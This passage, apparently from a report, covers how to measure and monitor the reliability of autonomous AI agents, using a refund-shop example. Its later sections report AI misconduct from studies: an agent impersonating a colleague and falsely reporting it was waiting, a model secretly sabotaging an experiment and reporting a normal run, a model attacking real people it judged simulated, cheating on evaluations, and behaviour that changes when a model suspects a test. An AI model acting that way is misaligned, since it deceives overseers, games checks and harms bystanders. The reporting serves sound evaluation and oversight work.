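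A second model can still help identify individual errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model to score the first model's answer without generating another answer. These scores identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, trivia and mathematics. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate estimator on labelled answers from seven language models. It predicted whether new answers from those models were right with an AUROC of 0.862, and worked to some extent on 13 models outside its training data.

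To estimate accuracy, though, a shop has to average such scores, which works only if they are calibrated in the new environment. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates reasoning models by their agreement, without labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average calibration error was 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for token probabilities. An error of 8 points is still too large for a 3% limit.

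A machine judge can also help estimate accuracy in a new environment if the rates at which it catches errors and wrongly flags right decisions stay the same. Suppose the earlier judge, which catches 80% of the model's errors and wrongly flags 1% of its right decisions, flags 7.3% of decisions in the new environment. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives an error rate of 8%. Subtracting the judge's old overcount of 0.6 points, as prediction-powered inference would with the old labels, gives only 6.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows in simulations that the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains unbiased when the model's accuracy changes but the judge's two rates don't. However, a judge without the 30-day rule would miss all 120 wrong approvals, so its rates would have changed.

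### What a few labels add

Labels from the new environment can distinguish the two shops, because employees at the 30-day shop would mark the late approvals as wrong. Suppose each shop labels 50 random claims and raises an alarm if it finds at least four errors. The 30-day shop, with its 14% error rate, would raise the alarm about 93% of the time, and the 60-day shop only 2% of the time. Fifty labels can therefore reveal a badly wrong estimate, but they are too few to show that a model meets the 3% limit.

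Fewer labels may be enough if the shop only has to choose between models. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 1,000 claims. Labelling those 40 shows which model is better on the batch, because the other 960 contribute equally to both scores. If one model is right on 28 and the other on 12, the difference in accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. But both models could be wrong on many of the 960, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is good enough.

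*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by studying adjustments that adapt an image classifier to new data as they arrive. One adjustment worked well when pictures in different styles arrived mixed together. When the pictures arrived grouped by class, the adjusted model's accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadjusted model. The paper's controller, PORTAL, uses a few labels to choose the better option for each batch, and it reached 51.3%. It stops asking for labels when no remaining label could change the choice, or when the possible gain is too small to justify another label. On one set of corrupted photographs, PORTAL reached 79.3% accuracy with about 612 labels, while another method reached 79.2% with 7,065.

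The labels have to represent the cases the model will decide. If one model is better by *Δ*, and the choice of labelled cases shifts the measured difference by *b*, the chance of choosing the worse model after *m* labels is approximately

*Φ*(−√*m* (*Δ* + *b*)/*σ*),

where *σ* measures how much the difference varies from case to case. Suppose the better model is ahead by one point, but the shop labels only escalated claims, which shifts the measured difference by three points in the other model's favour. With *σ* at 0.3, the chance of choosing the worse model is 75% after 100 labels and 98% after 1,000. Extra labels make the shop more certain of the wrong answer.

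### Which decisions the estimates can support

There is fairly good evidence that agreement between models can be used to rank them by accuracy when the differences are large. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four models read the directions of symbols on eye charts, each in two modes. Across the eight combinations, the rate of agreement with the majority answer had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. But one model with 64.1% accuracy agreed with the majority 67.7% of the time, so agreement can rank models well and still differ from their accuracy by more than three percentage points. The paper also warns that the models shared a bias towards the correct answer on one chart, so they could agree and be right for the wrong reason.

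Ranking environments for a single model is harder when the mix of right answers changes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 measures for ranking and found that the *nuclear norm* was the most robust. If *P* is a table with a row of probabilities for each of *n* cases and a column for each of *k* answers, the measure is

‖*P*‖_* / √(min(*n*, *k*) × *n*),

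where ‖*P*‖_* is the sum of the table's singular values. It is high when a model is confident and spreads its judgments across the possible answers. A perfect, fully confident refund model would score 1 at a shop where half the claims deserve approval, but only 0.85 where 95% do. Ranked by this measure, the second shop would look harder, although the model makes no errors at either. Deng and colleagues report that the measure copes with moderate imbalance and may fail when the imbalance is severe.

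These methods are better suited to raising an alarm, because a false alarm costs little. At the refund-only shop's prices, returning to human review when the model's error rate is still 2% wastes $2 per claim, while failing to return when it has reached 14% loses $22. A fall in estimated accuracy is therefore a good reason to restore human review, even if the estimate is often wrong. A steady estimate is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a new refund rule may not affect the estimate at all.

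The estimates can't establish that a model meets a strict limit. If a method is typically wrong by 1.6 points, a model with an estimated error rate of 2% could easily have a true rate of 3.6%, and the estimates are much further off on new kinds of cases. The returns shop, with its break-even rate of 21%, could tolerate an estimate that was wrong by ten points, but it doesn't need one because it opens every parcel within a day and can count the model's errors directly.

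## Forecasting success on tasks of many steps

So far the refund model has made one judgment per claim. An agent handling the same claim might take 50 steps, including searching for the order, reading the returns policy, asking the customer for a photograph, issuing the payment and updating the stock record. Its success is harder to forecast because each action changes what it sees next. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order at step 3, everything it reads afterwards concerns the wrong order. An audit that started every step from correct records would not include inputs affected by earlier mistakes.

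*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was kept. The agent changed the name of the account it was using to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Most of those reports would look harmless if they were scored one at a time.

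### Fifty steps at 99%

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and any error ruins the task, then the task succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. A 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 95% of the time when each step is 99.9% reliable. At 99% per step, the probability of success falls below half at 69 steps.

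To meet the refund shop's 97% requirement on a 50-step task, each step would have to succeed 99.94% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 4,900 labelled steps without an error. The shop would do better to run the agent on whole tasks and score the results. Ninety-nine runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 3% with the same confidence, just as 99 claims without an error did for single judgments. This would take about as many steps, but the bound would hold whether or not errors at different steps are independent.

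### When steps depend on one another

Raising the average success rate per step to the power of the number of steps gives too pessimistic a forecast when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose each task has 50 steps and steps succeed 99% of the time on average, but the rate is 100% in half of the tasks and 98% in the other half. All of the easy tasks and 36% of the hard ones then succeed, for a total of 68%, while the formula predicts 61%.

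Differences among the steps of a single task have the opposite effect. If an agent always gets 49 steps right and always fails the fiftieth, its average accuracy per step is 98% and the formula predicts 36% success, but the agent never succeeds. *LEAD* (2026) reports this problem on long puzzles, where one step that a model consistently got wrong made success practically impossible. A majority vote over several runs didn't help, because the runs made the same error.

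Coding agents' failures within a task are strongly correlated. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave agents 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, such as upgrading a program through successive versions of a language. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the requests and completed the whole chain in 18.5% of attempts. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed only about 6% of chains, even if every chain had just five requests.

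Agents can also notice and repair their errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs 80% of those errors before they do damage, its chance of success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. But an unrepaired error can cause others. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Those figures include steps taken after an agent had made an error, so they don't show that an agent that has made no errors becomes more error-prone as it continues. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that in 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, the agent's earlier errors seem to have misled it.

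Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs, looking for missed chances to recover. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had received or written something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

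Accuracy per step is a poor basis for forecasting success on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. According to the survey, long runs tend to end either well or very badly, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. Researchers use two measures of this. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* do. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded runs of a task, the unbiased estimates are

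pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),
pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

which an evaluator then averages over tasks.

Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If it runs a randomly chosen task *k* times, its chance of succeeding at least once and its chance of succeeding every time are both 60%, whatever the value of *k*. The second agent has a 60% chance of succeeding on each run of any task. Over five runs, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance of succeeding every time.

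The shop handles each claim once, so if all errors cost the same, both agents would lose it the same amount of money. Consistency matters because it makes failures easier to locate. The shop could test the steady agent on each kind of task, let it handle the kinds it always gets right, and give the rest to employees, but it couldn't divide the work this way with the erratic agent.

Finding the safe tasks requires many runs. If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it succeeds in all 20 runs, the upper limit falls to 14%.

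Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. They scored the final state of the company's records, so a refund on the wrong order counted as a failure even if the agent reported success.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
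| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra is far more consistent. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so a demonstration of only its best runs would be very misleading. Most failures began with a tool error or a failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from, and some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

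The choice between two leading models can depend on how success is measured. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with five runs per task, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and on at least one run for 36. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it on all five for 9 tasks and on at least one for 47. Astra suits a user who must rely on a single attempt, and Opus one who can check several and keep the best.

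### Fifteen models and twelve measures

The broadest study of agents' reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Each agent attempted each task five times, and the researchers calculated 12 measures.

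| Property | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

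The outcome consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that fails all five of its runs therefore scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five, while an agent that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. Small samples also inflate the score, and an agent whose outcomes were coin tosses would average 0.2 over five runs.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, so its runs vary more. Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but some remained sensitive to rewording.

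Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination didn't improve on GAIA's open-ended tasks and got worse in some of the newest models.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but still had little practical use. For most models, accepting only the highest-confidence runs was no better than accepting runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most common safety violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for the refund shop.

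The study ran the agents in one way on each benchmark and used a language model to judge safety. Where possible, it turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than they were in the study.

### Errors in the benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably. It also improved measured safety and predictability for almost all agents, with the largest gain in calibration.

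Errors in an answer key can make an agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent is right on all 50 tasks and 95% confident each time, but the key is wrong on 24. The agent would score 52%, which is 43 percentage points below its confidence. In the study, removing tasks with wrong answers in the key didn't reliably improve consistency. This makes sense, because a wrong key marks the same correct answer wrong on every run.

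Coding benchmarks have similar faults. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, that flagged 38.3% of sampled tasks for vague instructions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Benchmarks can also accept solutions that skip the required computation. In an early version of one of Zeng and colleagues' tests, a program that stored and reused its answers appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the genuine solution. They fixed this by changing the inputs on every call.

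### Asking an agent whether it will succeed

A deployer could ask the agent to forecast its own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. The same model did each task and, in a separate session, estimated the chance of success. For estimates made before the work began, it could read the existing code but not run or change it. For estimates made afterwards, it could inspect the finished solution. In a variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

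| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after finishing | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

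All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. An AUROC of 0.62 is of little use in deciding whether to grant autonomy. If the scores followed bell curves, GPT would succeed on only about half of the tasks in its most confident 20%.

Forecasts made before starting a task seem to distinguish successes from failures better than those made after finishing, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution makes a model more confident. But the 95% intervals are too wide to establish this. GPT's interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before starting and 0.46 to 0.70 after finishing. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, so there are few successes to compare with its failures.

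Estimates made during the work were no more helpful. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was similar whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Consulting other models didn't solve the problem either. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

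### What recalibration can fix

Past results can correct a model's overconfidence. A common method, *Platt scaling*, replaces a stated confidence *q* with

*q*′ = *σ*(*a* × logit(*q*) + *b*),

where logit(*q*) = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), *σ* reverses that conversion, and the user chooses *a* and *b* to fit earlier outcomes. For GPT's forecasts after finishing, this reduced the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one. Looking for bugs reduced it only to 30, and lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad solutions.

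Recalibration can't improve discrimination. When *a* is positive, it keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.58. The corrected estimates probably all lie close to 35%. They would help a manager predict how many of 100 tasks will succeed, but not decide which ones to check.

Looking for bugs may add some information for the other two models. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed solutions and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

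### Better forecasts in other settings

Self-forecasts can discriminate better when tasks vary more in difficulty. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, as simulated household robots. The 100 tasks ranged from waving to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. Before starting, each model predicted which parts of the task it would complete and gave its confidence in the prediction. The AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87, much higher than in the coding study. The wide range of difficulty probably explains part of this, because it is easier to tell that waving will go better than a long cleaning job than to rank 100 hard software problems.

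The models were still overconfident. On tasks held back from the fitting, recalibration reduced the error of these forecasts from 14–55 points to 7–13 points. For another kind of judgment, whether the latest action had helped, Gemini's error fell to 0.03 points because all its corrected scores fell into a single band, so they hardly distinguished one judgment from another. The robots also misjudged events they had just observed. After eating an aubergine, one reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress on eating bread.

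Training can improve a model's self-assessment. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. Reinforcement learning raised one four-billion-parameter model's score for these decisions on mathematics problems from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect, without reducing its ability to solve them. Training the same model to copy the right decision lowered the score to 0.41 and removed most of its mathematical ability.

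These were single questions, not agent tasks, and the definition of success was lenient. A mathematics question counted as one the model should attempt if at least one of five answers was right. A model trained this way could learn to attempt questions it gets wrong four times in five. Training for autonomy would need to require success on all or nearly all attempts.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied a similar idea to whole tasks, training a small agent to state at each step its confidence that the task would succeed. On recorded runs in two text games and a simulated online shop, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a simple predictor using only the step number and the length of the output did better in both games, presumably because failing runs tend to be longer.

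In live tests, the agent's confidence at its first step identified many of the tasks it would fail. It was much less useful for distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The shop could therefore use the agent's confidence to help choose which tasks to delegate, but not to decide when to stop a run.

### When confidence becomes informative

On research tasks, confidence may become useful only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the confidence of five openly available models as they searched the web to answer difficult questions. The AUROC was 0.85 at the final step, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through or 0.70 when 90% of the way through.

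They attribute this largely to agents changing their approach. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one detectable change of approach, and the average run had 8.5. Confidence in an approach that the agent later abandons is weak evidence about the final answer. Self-correction can therefore make early forecasts less informative even as it makes agents more successful.

The final AUROC of 0.85 is much better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. This may be because a research agent can compare its answer with the clues in the question, whereas a coding agent can't see the hidden tests. Confidence reported at the end of a run can prevent harm only if the agent's actions don't take effect before then. The refund shop could hold each payment until the agent has finished and given its confidence.

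### Models released since summer 2026

Newer models are no longer uniformly overconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) compared coding agents' estimates of their test scores with their actual scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated, sometimes predicting scores in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. On one project, however, Sol and Opus 5 predicted about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

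AI models are still weak at recognising bad code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23% of wrong solutions and 8% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected 60% of wrong solutions, but also 58% of correct ones. Astra is stricter, but its verdict is almost no help in judging whether the code works. If a company used Astra to check its agents' code automatically, most of the rejected work could be correct.

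The earlier pattern therefore holds in part. GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent on business tasks than Kimi K3, and some models no longer overestimate their performance. Discrimination still depends heavily on the task, and neither its strength in simulated homes nor its weakness in code review reliably predicts how well it will work on refunds.

### Would a capable enough agent make these measures redundant?

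Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. They don't see this as a reason for developers to concentrate on capability and let reliability follow, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The argument has some force even when an agent is less than perfect. If an agent's average success is *s*, it succeeds in all *k* runs on at least 1 − *k*(1 − *s*) of the tasks. An agent that averages 99% would therefore succeed in all five of five runs on at least 95% of tasks. It would also meet the refund shop's 97% requirement, whether or not its few failures were predictable.

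Lower average success rates are of little use for predicting consistency. A model that averages 58% could succeed in all 20 runs on anywhere from 0% to 58% of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are far apart within that range. On the retail tasks in the same study, the best models succeeded only about 80% of the time.

More capable agents also tend to get longer tasks. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the agent can take 500 steps instead of 50 before its chance of success falls to 61%. If the deployer then delegates tasks ten times as long, the failure rate will not fall.

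Average success also leaves out how severe the failures are, as it does for single judgments. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster.

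## Why an estimate may stop holding after deployment

Audits, confidence thresholds and forecasts for long tasks all rely on cases from before a grant of autonomy to predict judgments made after it. The estimate holds only while the mix of claims and the model's chance of error on each kind of claim stay roughly the same. The mix can change for outside reasons or because of the grant itself. The chance of error on a given kind can change because somebody updates the model, or because the model behaves differently when it treats a case as a test.

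Good results on one test are also weak evidence about conditions nobody tested. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a study in which Stanford researchers scored more than 500 image models on five kinds of reliability, including calibration and accuracy on slightly altered data. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five, so a change that raises one score might not improve performance in real use, which none of the five measures directly. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on other data. Today's language models all start that way, so the result applies less directly to them.

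### The world changes

Suppose that after Christmas, claims about ceramics rise from 10% to 30% of the refund shop's total. The model judges each kind of claim as well as before, but its overall error rate rises from 2% to 5% because it makes more mistakes on ceramics. An audit that was accurate in November would therefore understate the error rate in January.

Rates of rarer faults also change after deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5 models in ChatGPT, such as deceiving users about the use of a tool. The typical rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of the variation. Williams and colleagues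 suggest that the most recent conversations are probably the best guide to the next ones.

### The grant changes the environment

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive, of which 20 are fraudulent. The model approves eight of the 20 and wrongly refuses seven honest customers. Its error rate is 1.5%, so the shop stops checking its decisions. Fraudsters learn that nobody is looking at the photographs, and fraudulent claims rise to 80. The model still catches 60% of them, but it now approves 32 and still refuses seven honest customers, which makes 39 errors in 1,060 claims, or 3.7%. It now fails the 3% test because more of the claims are fraudulent, even though it judges each kind of claim as accurately as before.

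The rise in fraud is a predictable response to the grant. If a fraudster spends $15 faking a photograph for a $60 refund and one attempt in five gets past employees, each attempt loses $3 on average. Once two in five succeed after the grant, each attempt gains $9 on average. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcomes it was meant to predict.

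Some fraudsters will also search for weak points. Suppose the model accepts one in every 50 kinds of forgery. An audit that used random forgeries would estimate its error rate on forgeries at 2%. Someone who tries 50 kinds at random has a 64% chance of finding one that works, and can then use that kind every time. Customers may also change their claims to fit the limits on the model's autonomy. If the model decides alone on claims below $100, a customer can split a $300 claim into four claims of $75.

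People may also stop filtering the inputs. Suppose 5% of claims arrive with a photograph too blurred to use, and employees used to ask those customers for another. The audit covered only claims with usable photographs, and the model erred on 1.5% of them. If nobody asks for better photographs once the model has autonomy, and it errs on 25% of the claims with blurred ones, its overall error rate rises to 2.7%.

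A pilot would reveal the blurred photographs within days. It is much less likely to reveal how fraudsters will adapt, because they have little reason to study a system that decides 5% of claims.

### The model, its instructions or its tools change

A developer can change a product's judgments without retraining the model. When Claude Fable 5 returned from an export ban in July 2026, users complained that it had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) had not changed. But a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A deployer who had audited Fable 5 would have been getting Opus 4.8's judgments on those tasks under Fable 5's name.

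In September, Anthropic released the same model in two versions: Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and paddo attributes the gap to safeguards against hacking that interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company had adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but that they would still block some. Each adjustment like this can change a deployer's error rate.

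The deployer can cause the same problem by changing the model's instructions or tools. In tests by Salem and colleagues, a change of instructions nearly tripled one small model's selective risk. Similarly, if the shop's order search starts returning only a customer's last ten orders, the model has less evidence than it had in the audit.

To check an update, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past claims. If they disagree on 12, the error rate on those 1,000 claims can't have moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, and labelling the 12 shows which version made fewer errors. Running the old version twice would also show how many judgments change between runs without any update. Repeating the check every week would help catch changes the developer doesn't announce.

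### When a model treats a case as a test

An *alignment evaluation* tests whether a model follows its instructions and rules when it has an opportunity to break them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests on a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

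The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it acted on it. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

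In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional workplaces and searched for serious misconduct. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI company, secretly replaced part of the experiment's data with zeros, and reported a normal run. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These are too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made sabotage more or less likely. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model mentioned no test, but they accept that it could have suspected one without saying so and that simulated deployments are "never perfect replicas of real ones".

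A model could plausibly be aware that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six openly available models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) similarly found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in one, although it studied the behaviour change in depth in only one model.

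The direction of any change is also hard to predict. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that test awareness had significant effects on safety behaviour, which differed between models. Heidari and colleagues cite work in which awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

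### Competence and conduct

All this evidence concerns *conduct*, meaning whether a model follows rules, reports honestly and makes a full effort. Conduct matters greatly for an agent that can send money, but it is different from *competence*, which is whether the model can reach the right judgment when it tries. A model that sabotages an experiment it objects to isn't, for that reason, more likely to mistake an old scratch for new damage.

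Tests of competence tend to overstate a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, where a model may appear to have a skill after exploiting a flaw in the task. Heidari and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered 1,266 difficult web-search questions. On two of them, after ordinary searches failed, it identified the test and decrypted the answer key, which would add at most 0.16 percentage points to its score.

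Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in both kinds of test. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or a test, and separately searched its reasoning for signs of awareness.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about how it is overseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
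| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise a mathematics test almost every time, but it rarely reasoned about oversight while taking one. On another benchmark cited by Heidari and colleagues, models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Both results suggest that test awareness distorts ordinary classification less than it distorts conduct, but neither measures error rates on anything like refund claims.

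If a model becomes more cautious under observation, as Kimi did, it will make fewer false approvals in an audit that looks like a test than in later use. The shop can measure this difference by running the same claims twice, once in the usual format and once with a line stating that this is an audit, and then labeling the claims on which the two judgments differ. An audit that sends real claims through the normal system gives the model few clues that it is being tested.

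### Replaying real traffic

Williams and colleagues used the same idea to forecast how models would behave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model counted misbehaviour in the replies. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the actual rates of misbehaviour, although they had revised the method after the model's release.

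The replays looked realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real use. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while a standard set of prompts that had caused trouble before did so in only seven.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Forecasts from replays were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. Replays are therefore more useful for spotting a change than for setting a precise limit. If a forecast of 1.5% is wrong by a factor of two, the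 true rate could be 3%.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

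Agents are harder to replay because an unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the simulating model didn't have those aids, the rate was 11.6%.

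The shop has an advantage over OpenAI because it can run an ordinary error audit, replaying last month's claims through a new model and having employees label its judgments. But those claims came from customers dealing with the old system, so they don't show how people will respond once the new model is granted autonomy. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

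### What weekly audits can catch

The remaining option is to keep auditing. Suppose the shop labels 200 random claims a week and raises an alarm if it finds seven or more errors. At an error rate of 1.5%, it would find three errors in an average week and raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the rate rose to 3%, it would find six errors in an average week and raise the alarm in only about 39% of weeks. If the rate jumped to 8%, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be more than 99%.

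A new forgery that accounts for one claim in 200 and always succeeds would raise the error rate from 1.5% to 2%. The alarm would sound in about 11% of weeks. At 7,000 claims a week, the forgery would cost the shop $7,000 a week until the alarm sounded.

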